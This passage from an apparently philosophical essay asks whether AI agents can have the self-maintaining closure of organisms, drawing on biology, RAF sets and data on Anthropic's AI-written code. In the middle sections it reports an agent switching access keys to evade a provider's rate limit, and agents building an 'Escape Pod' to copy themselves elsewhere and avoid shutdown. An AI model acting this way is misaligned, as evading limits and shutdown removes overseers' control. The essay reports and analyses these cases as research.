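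The sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* is at an earlier stage of such a partnership. It eats algae, keeps their chloroplasts working in its gut cells, and can then live for months on light alone. The chloroplast's own genes encode only one of twelve enzymes essential for photosynthesis. Hernández and Vecchi think the slug supplies some of the missing proteins using genes that its ancestors acquired from the algae, but biologists have disputed the evidence for this transfer.

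In such cases, they argue, the partnership as a whole may be closed, because each partner helps make the other's constraints. They treat this as a matter of degree, with *Prochlorococcus* and its neighbours at one end, *Paulinella* at the other, and the slug somewhere in between. An endosymbiont can be a living part of a closed system without being closed by itself.

#### Newborns and people on life support

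Bich's reasoning extends to newborns and patients, though he doesn't discuss them. A newborn can't feed itself or keep itself warm for long, and for the first few months it also relies on antibodies from its mother. Antibodies are constraints, so the baby depends on its mother for more than supplies. But its cells already make their own proteins and membranes, and its immune system gradually replaces the mother's antibodies with its own.

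A patient on a ventilator is a harder case. The ventilator channels air into the lungs and is unchanged after each breath, so it is a constraint. The patient didn't make it and can't repair it, and may die within minutes if it stops. In these respects the ventilator is like an agent's server. Yet nobody thinks connecting someone to a ventilator stops them from being a self-producing organism.

A ventilator takes over breathing, but the patient's body still does thousands of other jobs, such as making blood cells, healing wounds and replacing the lining of the gut. So relying on an outside constraint can't be enough to rule out closure, even if losing that constraint would be fatal. Anyone who argues that agents lack closure has to find some other difference between them and organisms.

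#### Does the same allowance let agents in?

Hernández and Vecchi endorse the view that a system maintains itself if the parts it produces can obtain the remaining parts from outside and keep them together as a unit. An agent might meet a literal reading of this condition, because it produces its scaffold and notes, and with enough money these could help it obtain a server and a copy of some weights.

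Bich's framework also covers systems that produce very little of what they depend on. He imagines a set of molecules, before the first cells, that catalyze each other's production but can't make a membrane. They would drift apart in open water, so they rely on a tiny pore in a rock to hold them together. Bich says this system would be closed in a basic way, though not fully autonomous. The pore wouldn't be part of the closed system, he says, because the molecules do nothing to produce it. One could similarly describe an agent's scaffold and notes as a small closed set that depends on surroundings much more elaborate than a pore.

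But the rock only keeps the molecules together, and the molecules themselves catalyze the reactions. A server's processor does more than house the agent, because it carries out every step of the agent's edits to its code.

This difference suggests a requirement between Montévil and Mossio's and Rosen's. We could apply Rosen's ban on outside makers to each part separately, rather than to the whole system at once, and count the parts whose makers are all inside the system. This would allow outside supplies and constraints that act on a supply before it arrives.

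A tapeworm would do well on this test because it makes its own ribosomes, which assemble its enzymes from amino acids. The patient would also do well, because the ventilator delivers oxygen but doesn't assemble any proteins. A mitochondrion would do badly by itself, and so would a virus, which relies on its host's ribosomes to make its proteins.

The agent would score zero. Whenever it rewrites part of its scaffold, the weights influence what it writes and the processor carries out the change, and people made both. Dividing the scaffold into more modules wouldn't raise the score, because the same weights and processor would still help produce every module. The two programs that restore each other would also score zero.

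Bich's molecules would probably fail this test because the pore affects every reaction that makes them, so the test is stricter than his idea of basic closure. It also requires separating constraints on a supply from constraints on production itself, which won't always be easy. Still, it explains why we can overlook a tapeworm's or a patient's dependence without having to overlook an agent's to the same extent.

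### Does paying for a server count as maintaining it?

One could object that this puts too much weight on who physically makes things. Most people in cities don't grow their food or build their homes, but we still say that they support themselves because they earn money and buy what they need. One could say the same of an agent that pays to rent its infrastructure.

An agent's dependence should matter in one sense. Masumori and colleagues define lifelike autonomy as an agent contributing to its own continued existence through its own activity. An agent that earned its rent would meet this condition, although the OpenLife agents needed an allowance. The condition doesn't require an agent to make anything.

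*Autoreflection* (2026) quotes a text about lacking money of its own that an agent called Ronin produced after a provider limited how often it could use its model. Ronin wrote that its human's bank account was the "hard constraint" on its thinking. It also reported building a system that switched to another access key whenever it reached a limit.

The paper interprets this as awareness of its situation. That is debatable, since models can write fluently about almost anything, but Ronin's description is close to correct. The money is a supply, while the human's permission to spend it is a constraint. Switching keys avoids the rate limit, but Ronin still needs that permission. If Ronin had its own money, it wouldn't need the permission, but it would still need a provider willing to sell it computing time.

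Food is a weak comparison for agents because it is a supply. Shelter is a better one because a house is a constraint that keeps rain out and heat in. Bich distinguishes birds' nests and beaver dams, which control conditions outside the body, from cases where organisms control each other's internal processes. We can group houses with nests and dams, whether their owners built or bought them.

But a server isn't much like a house, because it does the physical work of running the agent. A homeowner's body makes its own new cells wherever the owner lives. Renting a server is more like renting a metabolism, and people don't buy anything quite like that. A ventilator comes closest, but it takes over only breathing.

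Bich also distinguishes coupled systems from integrated ones. Two systems are merely coupled if each supplies materials that the other uses in its own processes. They are integrated if each controls the process that produces or maintains parts of the other. An agent that pays rent for a server seems merely coupled to its provider, because the provider spends the money on electricity, staff and spare parts, and the agent has no say in how anyone repairs the server.

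If the agent stopped paying, the server would stay intact and the provider would rent it to someone else. The agent's $70 a week therefore mainly maintains its access to the server, rather than the server itself. If every customer stopped paying, the provider would eventually have to stop repairing its machines, so customers do maintain them collectively, but one agent's share is tiny.

An agent might own a computer, detect a failing disk, order a replacement and tell a technician how to install it. With a robot, it could even install the disk itself, and we could then fairly say that it had repaired the computer. But it would have done so with a disk that someone else made. Similarly, a hermit crab that outgrows its shell moves into another one that a snail made.

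So paying for infrastructure can count as maintaining it, particularly if the agent also manages the repairs, but not as producing it. This distinction matters less to someone who wants to shut an agent down, who should care a lot about whether it can pay its bills. But it matters for a theory that distinguishes organisms from machines by whether they make their own parts, because buying a part isn't evidence of having made it.

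### Is training an origin or a continuing dependence?

The weights raise a different problem, because developers usually train them before the agent starts work. *Layered Mutability* divides a persistent agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training alignment, self-narrative, memory and weight-level adaptation. The first two are this earlier training, in which developers produce the model and then shape its behaviour. One could therefore see them as part of the agent's origin, like inheriting a genome.

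Organisms don't create themselves either. Mossio and Bich say that closure involves a system maintaining itself, not generating itself. Every animal began with a cell that its parents made, and nobody concludes from this that animals lack closure.

Having a designer doesn't by itself prevent a system from becoming closed later. Dog breeders choose what dogs should be like, but dogs still grow and maintain their own bodies. This weakens Rubin and colleagues' point that artificial systems usually contain a degree of heteronomy because designers impose constraints and choose what the system should do.

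Something that comes from outside the body can become part of the body's self-maintenance, depending on what happens after it is implanted. A transplanted kidney comes from another person, but it becomes part of the recipient's self-maintenance because the recipient's blood nourishes it and its cells keep replacing their own worn proteins. A pacemaker does not, because the body never renews any of it, and a surgeon has to replace it when the battery runs down.

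An agent's weights seem more like the pacemaker. An organism inherits its genome, but its cells constantly repair their DNA and copy it when they divide. An agent normally only reads its weights. Even in SEAL, where the model writes its own training data, a program the researchers run changes the weights.

However, a defender of agents could reasonably argue that if copying is enough for a cell's genome, it should be enough for an agent's weights. A cell copies and repairs a genome that it didn't design and can't deliberately improve. An agent can similarly check its weights for damage and restore them from a backup.

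I think this reply works for the information, but there is still a difference in the equipment that copies it. A cell copies its DNA with enzymes that it makes itself, partly by reading that same DNA, whereas an agent copies its weights with a processor and a disk that came from factories. The argument about weights therefore becomes the argument about hardware.

It may also matter less than it seems whether training is an origin or a continuing dependence, because the weights fall outside the closed set either way. If the weights never need renewing, the agent's dependence on training ended when training did, but nothing in the agent produces the weights, so they can't belong to a closed set. If they do need renewing, perhaps because the model's knowledge goes out of date and clients stop hiring it, the dependence continues, and at present only a developer can renew them.

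The dependence is even more immediate for agents that call a model through a company's service, because they have no copy of the weights to back up. Such an agent needs the developer's permission at every step, which is very different from having once depended on parents to come into existence.

### Would better self-maintenance remove the dependence?

Even an agent that edited its code and memory perfectly would depend on chips it didn't make and weights it didn't train.

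Mossio and Bich's discussion of the water cycle helps explain why an agent's dependence matters. A river digs and reshapes its own bed, but the cycle would continue even if it didn't, because other things, such as the slope of the ground, keep the water moving. Similarly, much of an agent's self-editing changes how it works, while the conditions that let it run come from elsewhere. The comparison isn't perfect, since an agent that has to earn money for its hosting may go offline if it can't repair the code it uses to find paid work. Even then, repairing the code doesn't produce the hardware the agent runs on.

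Better self-maintenance could even increase the dependence. An agent that is good at improving itself will probably switch to the strongest model it can afford, which ties it to one of the few companies that offer such models. An agent that settled for a weaker model with public weights would be harder to cut off.

None of this shows that the dependence is permanent. When Rubin and colleagues list what language models get from outside, they are describing contemporary systems. Their list would rule out closure in future agents only if agents could never take over making their own weights and hardware. Rubin and colleagues also argue more broadly that no algorithm can fully capture closure, but that objection applies to all software, regardless of who owns the data centre.

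Other theorists leave the possibility open. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is very unlikely because it seems to require complex chemistry, but they accept that their theory would have to recognize any case that was found. López-Díaz and Gershenson define autonomy as the internal regeneration of a system's constitutive constraints, a condition on what the system does, not what it is made of. They also deny that having a purpose of its own is enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

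The weights would probably be the easier of the two to take over. An agent with enough money could rent processors, train a successor to its current model and switch to it. The agent would then have produced its own weights, which would make one of Rubin and colleagues' objections much weaker. But it would still score zero on the part-by-part test, because someone else's processors would have carried out the training. To change that, it would also have to make processors and the machines that make them, and a system that did so would be much larger than an agent on a server.

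## Does closure count if it exists only in software that can be paused and copied?

The part-by-part test counts the processor among the things that produce every file an agent edits. Someone who thinks only organization matters could object that the processor is part of the world the agent lives in, roughly as the laws of chemistry are for a cell, and that no organism has to make its own world.

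This view has a long history in biology. As Rubin and colleagues recount, the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky proposed in 1954 that biologists should ignore the material of organisms and study the relations between their functions. His student Rosen built on this approach. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, adds that every known organism relies on a physics that happens to suit it. If this view is right, we can look for closure among an agent's data and programs alone. The most explicit attempt to do this for AI uses a theory from origin-of-life research.

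### Networks that make their own catalysts

Kauffman proposed that a sufficiently varied mixture of molecules would contain a group whose members catalyze each other's production. The modern version is called a RAF set, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". Hordijk and Steel (2018), in *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization*, define it as a set of reactions that meets two conditions, where "food" means any molecule that the surroundings supply:

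- **Food-generated.** Starting from the food, the reactions in the set can make all the ingredients they need.
- **Reflexively autocatalytic.** Every reaction has at least one catalyst that is either food or a product of the set.

Suppose the food consists of two molecules, a and b, and there are two reactions:

- r₁: a + b → ab, with aba as the catalyst
- r₂: ab + a → aba, with b as the catalyst

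The first reaction makes the ab that the second one needs, and the second makes the aba that speeds up the first. Both conditions hold, so this is a RAF set. There is no aba at the beginning, so the first reaction must initially happen slowly, without a catalyst.

Hordijk and Steel report that chemists have built such a network from 16 RNA molecules, and that nearly all of the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* forms another. They consider RAF sets necessary but not sufficient for life-like behaviour.

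One reason for this caution is that a RAF set's catalysts may be food, meaning molecules supplied from outside. The single reaction a + b → ab, catalysed by a, counts as a RAF set even though nothing in the set makes a. Kim and Sönmez (*Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, 2026) prove that in large random networks a RAF set can be almost certain to appear even when catalysis is concentrated in one molecule. Because the catalysts can come from outside, Rubin and colleagues deny that RAF sets have the closure found in Rosen's systems, which must make their own catalysts.

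### What counts as a catalyst in a language model?

In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) apply RAF sets to AI. Gabora and Steel had already applied them to human thought in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017). The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Role | In chemistry | In a mind | In a language model |
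|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Molecule | Mental representation | Internal representation, stored as a list of numbers |
| Reaction | Chemical reaction | Operation such as deduction or analogy | Attention step |
| Catalyst | Enzyme or metal ion | Stimulus or thought that sets off the operation | Query |
| Food | Molecules from the surroundings | Sensory input and existing knowledge | Text in the prompt and representations learned in training |

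In an attention step, the model updates its representation of one word using information from others. It computes a query for that word, compares it with each of the other words, and averages their information, giving the best matches the most weight. The query determines the weights without being used up, so it is reasonable to call it a catalyst. Vieira and Gabora add that earlier steps produced the query, and they see this as the essence of reflexive autocatalysis.

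But that makes the query a link in a chain that need not form a loop. A model's layers run in order, so within one pass no later query helps make an earlier one. A chain can still satisfy the definition if its first catalyst is food and each later catalyst comes from the step before. A loop forms only when the model's output becomes part of its next input. Even then, the weights that turn each representation into a query stay outside the loop, because running the model never produces them.

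*Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) proves that any food-generated set can be made into a RAF set by assigning suitable catalysts, and that there are infinitely many ways to do so. Chemists can test which molecules speed up a reaction, but for a language model the theorist has to decide what counts as speeding up a thought, so the RAF label means little there without independent evidence.

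Vieira and Gabora have hardly any such evidence yet. They describe three toy experiments:

- A random network had 20 elements, 50 possible reactions and 3 kinds of food. When each element had less than about a 12% chance of catalyzing any given reaction, the largest RAF set contained fewer than five reactions. Above about 15%, it quickly grew to include most of them.
- In a random graph of 100 points, a large connected cluster appeared once the chance of a link between two points reached about 1%. Mathematicians have expected this since 1960.
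- A two-layer model trained on an invented language learned to focus its attention more narrowly.

Only the last experiment involved a language model, and attention would also have become focused in a model that had simply learned to look at the previous word. Vieira and Gabora present the experiments as illustrations and leave the search for RAF sets in real models to future work. They suggest only that a prompt may set off a temporary RAF set in current models, which dissolves when the task changes.

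An agent with persistent memory might do better, since its notes outlast the prompt. We could treat incoming messages and the weights as food, edits as reactions, and the notes and code that guide the edits as catalysts. The invented agent would then qualify fairly easily, but unfortunately so would the two short programs that restore each other.

### Models that produce their successors' weights

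Hintze's experiments are better evidence that software can produce important parts of itself. He built very small language models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, that reproduce through a text he calls a genome. The simplest genome is 1,791 characters of program code. A model writes it out when prompted, and the computer runs it to train a new model to write the same genome. Each model thus supplies both the program and the text used to train its successor's weights.

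Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and had each model write 20 genomes. The models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other genomes contained copying errors, all of which were fatal. When he added comments that the computer ignores, a harmless error appeared in one comment, and the model's descendants inherited it.

None of the agents in earlier sections makes its own weights, so this is a real step toward closure. But the parent model doesn't renew any part of itself. The loop runs from one generation to the next, which makes it reproduction rather than self-maintenance. The two are distinct, since most mules can't reproduce but still maintain themselves.

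The method doesn't yet work for capable models either. A large model would have to pass on what it has learned as well as its genome, which Hintze considers technically and economically infeasible for now.

### Does the program make any difference to its hardware?

Hintze's models need a separate program, "the box", to run their code and collect their output. He compares the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell. The box applies the same rules to every genome, including broken genomes.

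A processor likewise runs a repair script the same way it runs a video game or a pointless loop. If an agent stops maintaining its notes and code, the processor still works and can run the next customer's program. But if a cell stops making the fatty molecules in its membrane, it eventually loses the membrane and everything that depended on it. So a software loop may maintain patterns of data, but it doesn't seem to maintain the physical things that make those patterns possible.

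Engineers designed computers so that a program doesn't depend on one particular machine. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains that each type of processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of operations it can carry out. Programs are combinations of these operations, so they run on any processor with the same list, however its circuits are arranged.

A computer's working memory ordinarily stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that soon leaks away, so the machine reads and rewrites it many times a second. An agent's current state therefore needs constant renewal, much like the contents of a cell. But the memory circuits, rather than the agent, do the renewing, and they would renew random noise in the same way.

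A defender of software closure can reply that this argument separates the program from the machine too sharply. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) describes software as "nothing more than the configuration of hardware". When an agent rewrites a note, it physically changes the disk. A cell doesn't maintain its lowest level either. It replaces worn-out enzymes but doesn't make or repair the carbon atoms in them, which would behave the same way in a lump of coal. If a cell only has to maintain an arrangement of atoms, the defender can argue, a program should only have to maintain an arrangement of charges.

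This is a good answer to the objection that software isn't physical, but it works less well for processors. Carbon atoms need no maintenance because they don't wear out, whereas processors eventually fail, which makes them much more like enzymes than atoms. The agent still depends on its processor even when it is described at a level that leaves the processor out.

One can also argue that what a program does affects the condition of its hardware. An agent with full control of a server could reduce the load on an overheating processor, or stop a faulty program from wearing out the disk with needless writes. The objection would then apply to agents as people usually run them, in data centres where the provider looks after the machines, but not to software in general. Even so, an agent that slows the wear on a processor is doing much less than producing one.

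### Files that last and agents that restart

Another objection concerns precariousness, a requirement that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced into the enactive approach, which treats thinking as arising from an organism's own activity. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes a definition of autonomous systems as processes that sustain an identity "under precarious circumstances". Flames are also liable to decay, so that alone isn't enough. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, Di Paolo's view is that only living systems actively work against their own decay.

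*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) examines the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One pattern, the glider, has five "on" squares and reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. It has to keep re-forming to exist, and changing a single square can destroy it. However, the glider doesn't have to maintain the grid or the rules.

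Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. For each, they argue, one has to ask which features are built into the system from the outset and which would fall apart without ongoing maintenance. Much of an AI agent is built in, since its weights, code and notes stay on disk whether or not it runs, and anyone with a backup can restart it after a failure.

Hintze discusses a 2023 argument that language models aren't alive, partly because people can switch them off and on again without the models being alive or dead. He replies that the test should be whether a model can have offspring that reproduce and inherit variation. This changes the test for life but doesn't really answer the point about restarting.

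#### What happens during a pause?

A glider in the Game of Life can also be paused by stopping the computer. No time passes in its world during the pause, so nothing can go wrong there. This suggests that we should measure a program's precariousness in the steps it runs rather than in clock time.

That works for the glider because its whole world stops with it, but an agent's world carries on during a pause. Its server lease runs out, websites change their interfaces, and other agents take its clients. After a month's pause, the invented agent might have no server and a good deal of broken code. A defender can fairly say that the agent's activity normally prevents these losses. But most of them leave the files intact, and a person with a new server could probably undo them in an afternoon.

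Organisms can also stop and start. Hordijk and Steel describe an experiment in which dried brine-shrimp eggs spent about six days at two degrees above absolute zero. After slow warming, the eggs hatched, and the shrimp grew up and reproduced. The eggs' organization had survived in their structure while their chemistry was stopped. By contrast, *E. coli* bacteria ground up into their molecules do nothing, even with all the nutrients they need.

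Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years, and some human embryos have developed into healthy children after about thirty years in liquid nitrogen. If spores and frozen embryos count as organisms with closure, the possibility of pausing an agent can't alone rule closure out.

The comparison with dormant organisms is weaker for an agent under ordinary conditions. Nobody can stop a warm mouse for a week and restart it, because its cells would decay. Organisms need drying, freezing or special protection to survive a standstill, and a spore-forming bacterium builds its own protective coat. Software can be paused without any of these, so an agent's activity contributes much less to the survival of its files than an organism's activity does to the survival of its cells.

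It is harder to find a biological equivalent for backups, since nobody can restore a dead mouse from an earlier copy. If researchers keep the backups, an agent's failure to look after itself may have no lasting consequences. But when agents keep backups for each other, restoring an agent is part of how the group maintains itself.

The OpenLife agents worked on a system they called an Escape Pod, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host had died. Masumori and colleagues say that none of the agents' systems of this kind is complete. A working version would resemble a spore in some ways, but someone would still have to provide a new host.

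#### Is an empty budget like decay?

OpenLife made survival uncertain by treating an empty budget as death. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) also treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build into a system and inspect. In its comparison of existing systems, persistent personal agents lack precariousness. Could a rule like OpenLife's make them precarious?

Masumori and colleagues report that budget pressure led their agents to save, wait and change strategy. Unlike the decay of an enzyme, however, this pressure came from a rule that the researchers could waive, and in effect they did so when they introduced the daily allowance.

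When an agent's budget reaches zero, nothing inside it has broken. Its files are unchanged, and someone can restart it with a command. Running out of budget is more like being eliminated from a game than starving.

A zookeeper who stops feeding an animal can also change their mind, but the decision kills the animal only because its body decays without food, and after a while food comes too late. Eviction from a rented server could become irreversible in a similar way if the provider wiped the disk and there was no other copy. Commercial rent is therefore closer to decay than a laboratory's budget rule is, especially as the provider has no experiment to keep going. It still differs from decay because the copy is lost when someone else deletes it, not because its parts wear out.

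### Can any program be closed?

Rosen objected more broadly that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could fully represent an organism. In his scheme, the makers depend on one another, so we can't fully specify any of them before the rest. Mathematicians call a definition "impredicative" when it refers to a whole that includes the thing it defines. *Naturalizing relevance realization* uses this kind of circularity to argue that agency and cognition aren't computational.

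Circularity alone doesn't make something uncomputable, though. The equation x = cos x defines x in terms of itself, but if you enter any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at the solution, about 0.739. To prove that an organism isn't computable, one has to show that no procedure of any kind would work for it.

In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho conclude that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they trace the proof to two assumptions, one of which is that, for machines, modelling a system by analysing it is simply the reverse of modelling it by combining parts. They also say that nobody had yet given a convincing example of a living system inside a computer,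 or a hard argument against modelling life as computation. Aloisius Louie, another student of Rosen's, objected that such refutations replace Rosen's definitions with looser ones.

#### Programs that never finish

Mossio and others published a computable version of Rosen's closure in 2009, but the dispute continues. Rubin and colleagues object that this version allows computations that never finish. If every computation must finish, they argue, the model fails and Rosen was right. They connect this with the halting problem, Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

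This is a weak defence. Operating systems and web servers have no natural end, and computers run them without difficulty, one step at a time. An agent's scaffold can work the same way. The halting problem also doesn't stop us from understanding particular programs. We can easily see, for example, that the two programs that restore each other will keep doing so for as long as the computer runs them. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional and say they aren't trying to settle the controversy.

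They usefully separate three claims that people make when they call life "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can capture everything about the system.
- Describing the system as an information processor doesn't explain it.

Only the first would make simulation impossible in principle. Someone might accept the third because they think such a description leaves out why food matters to a bacterium, but they could still simulate the bacterium.

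Rubin and colleagues also point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, relies on measured structures and doesn't match real proteins perfectly. But the limits of one program don't prove that no algorithm could do better.

#### Simulating closure and having it

The enzymes in a simulated cell build only a simulated membrane, and running the simulation doesn't turn the laptop into a cell. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, wrote Rosen's scheme in a language for modelling interacting processes. They then discussed how far their model was a true realization of the scheme, which getting a model to run doesn't establish by itself.

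When an agent repairs its code, the repair is real, not simulated, because code that didn't work before now does. Hintze's models also really produce other models, even though Rosen argued that self-reproducing automata are an inconsistent model of organisms.

Rosen's claim, if true, would limit how well programs can represent cells, but it wouldn't prevent an agent's files from maintaining one another. We can test whether they do by removing some and seeing what happens, as in López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure. The agent's dependence on its processor is a much better reason than Rosen's claim to doubt that the agent is closed.

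### Computation that dies with its machine

Some researchers want to give up the separation between software and hardware. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in 2022 and called it "mortal computation". If every chip's connections differ slightly in ways that nobody has measured, a model that learns on one chip can exploit its quirks, but the model's weights will be useless on any other. Kleiner quotes Hinton as saying that such a computation "dies with the hardware". Kleiner classes all contemporary AI as "immortal" because its weights work on other machines.

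A mortal agent would be more precarious than today's agents because a backup of its weights wouldn't restore its abilities if the chip broke. If the chip's quirks drifted with age, the agent would also have to keep learning to maintain those abilities, so some of its upkeep would depend on its own activity.

Someone might still be able to pause the agent if the chip kept its settings without power. The agent would also depend on a chip it did not make, just as a key worn to fit one old lock is useless once the lock breaks but does nothing to maintain the lock.

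Alexander Ororbia, who develops the idea in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), also calls for physical structures that can change and repair themselves, and for systems that start with directives such as preserving their own identity and organization. Hardware that repaired itself would bring an agent much closer to closure, even if its software could be copied.

Such machines have practical drawbacks that might deter developers. *Mortal Computation* (2023) concedes that the programs could be brittle and less universal. A developer can now train one set of weights and run it on thousands of processors, whereas each mortal machine would have to learn for itself. A mortal agent also couldn't escape a shutdown by copying itself to another provider, as Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to do.

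## Could a larger system that includes the agent be closed?

An agent running on a self-repairing chip would still need someone to make the chip. A larger system could include the chip factory in one of two ways. We could count the people, firms and power stations that keep the agent running as parts of the system, which would change only our description of it. Or machines could take over those people's work, which would change how the agent is actually kept running.

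### Counting the people in

Nothing inside the invented agent makes its weights, processors or power lines. A larger system that also includes the developer, the chip makers, the hosting provider and the grid's staff does make them. These people in turn depend on the equipment, since pumps bring their water and hospitals treat their illnesses. So the larger system meets Montévil and Mossio's definition fairly easily.

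Rosen's definition requires everything that makes part of the system to be inside it, so the boundary has to extend further. For instance, trees produced the wood in people's houses, and plants and microbes make vitamins that human enzymes need to function. Once the system includes most of the living world, little comes from outside except sunlight.

We learn very little about the agent by drawing the boundary this wide, though. Brown and Vittadello point out that a tree in the Amazon and an earthworm in Melbourne don't form a system by themselves, because removing either would make no difference to the other. But both belong to the network of processes that makes up the biosphere. An agent could be part of a closed civilization in the same loose sense.

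Brown and Vittadello also show that a graph that is closed, but not strictly closed, can consist of separate cycles joined by one-way paths. Suppose one cycle contains farms, factories and people, and another contains the agent's work, earnings, payments and hosting. A path runs from the first cycle to the second because people make the servers. The whole graph is closed even if no path runs back, in which case the agent depends on a civilization that could continue without it.

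Whether an agent helps to maintain the system that maintains it depends on the work it does. The thousand pieces of music that uro composed in OpenLife probably don't help to maintain anything people depend on. But if the invented agent writes the program that controls a town's water pumps, its work helps to sustain the people who maintain its server. People managed without such agents a few years ago, so for now the agents are at most a minor part of the loop.

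### Does a part share the autonomy of the whole?

A liver cell belongs to a closed system, the body, and is also closed itself, because it makes its own proteins and membranes. An enzyme in that cell belongs to both systems, but it is only one of thousands of small contributors to making the things that make it. We can call the body autonomous, and perhaps the cell, without calling the enzyme autonomous.

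The agent is closer to the enzyme. A larger system can include the agent's makers, but they are still outside the agent. Even if a civilization is autonomous because it maintains itself, the thermostats and traffic lights that help maintain it are not autonomous for that reason.

Masumori and colleagues focus more on the agent's connections than on its boundary. They say that an OpenLife agent persists through "enabling relations" with budgets, platforms, human oversight and other agents. They cite a separate 2026 paper by Masumori on enabling relations for the idea that alignment should mean fitting into a society rather than obeying it. They think an agent whose survival depends on others might have reasons to remain compatible with them. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they say the experiment was too contained for this to guarantee safety.

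The OpenLife agents built some of these relations themselves. To show that an agent was running independently, and wasn't just a person pasting in a model's output, they devised three kinds of evidence:

- a credential for getting through an authentication gateway unaided
- a continuous record of running on its own budget
- signatures from established agents that recognized it as a continuing peer

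In one arrangement, agents sign short digital fingerprints of each other's stored memories. Each agent's reputation then depends on the others' signatures, and its own signatures support their reputations. This is a loop of mutual dependence that no single agent could form. But it only maintains reputations and doesn't replace failed hardware such as disks.

An enabling relation also means only that an agent needs something, not that the agent helps to make it. An agent that depends completely on a sponsor has many enabling relations. The idea therefore helps describe how an agent survives, but it applies equally to heteronomous and autonomous systems.

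### A society that consists of communication

So far we have treated people and machines as parts of one system. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who adapted autopoiesis to social theory, would have objected. In his theory, society consists of communications that lead to further communications, and a mind consists of thoughts that lead to further thoughts. Minds and societies influence each other through language, but neither is part of the other.

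Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) apply this theory to AI in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*. They call a data centre or a working neural network "allopoietic", meaning that others construct it, it relies on outside inputs and it can't reproduce its own components. It remains allopoietic even when placed next to a self-producing society. A language model's text can become part of society's communication because people read and answer it, but the machine that computed it stays outside that communication.

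They also describe how models are renewed through society. Users give feedback, policymakers argue about rules, companies adjust how they deploy models, and researchers revise the data and training methods. The next model incorporates the results. A model's output therefore feeds back into its successor's weights, but nearly every step of this loop depends on people.

Other theorists have proposed that technology forms a self-producing system. In André Reichel's 2011 proposal, technology develops by repeatedly sorting its operations into those that work and those that fail. Zönnchen and colleagues discuss this proposal and consider such uses of "autopoiesis" (self-production) more metaphorical than exact. They say in particular that nobody has shown that technology can do what Luhmann called re-entry, where a system uses the distinction between itself and its surroundings in its own operations.

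This requirement is reasonable for a system that is supposed to make sense of the world, but not for every closed system. By their own account, the immune system distinguishes the body's cells from invaders without observing itself doing so. A chain of factories could likewise produce all its own parts without a concept of itself.

They also consider whether computers already reproduce themselves. Programs called compilers turn human-written code into machine instructions, so in a sense computers construct other computing machines. They answer that human developers are the real authors of the code. In a footnote, they add that language models now write code too but set this complication aside, which has become much harder to do since they published the paper in May 2025.

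### How much of an AI company can run without people?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September.

Writing code is only part of the work, so in September Anthropic published broader figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 杨 reports the main ones in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was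 fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time. The 26% is an estimate because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they led.

An April 2026 experiment gives a better idea of what people still contribute. Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

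Models are also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models to suggest a next step from what was known at the time. A separate model, which was given the outcome of each session, compared these suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 higher 51% of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 higher 64% of the time. The test only covered moments when researchers had done badly, so it doesn't show that models have better judgment overall. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

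An outside assessment by the nonprofit evaluator METR reached a similar conclusion. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and says AI helped mainly by assisting researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

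#### Is there already a closed pair?

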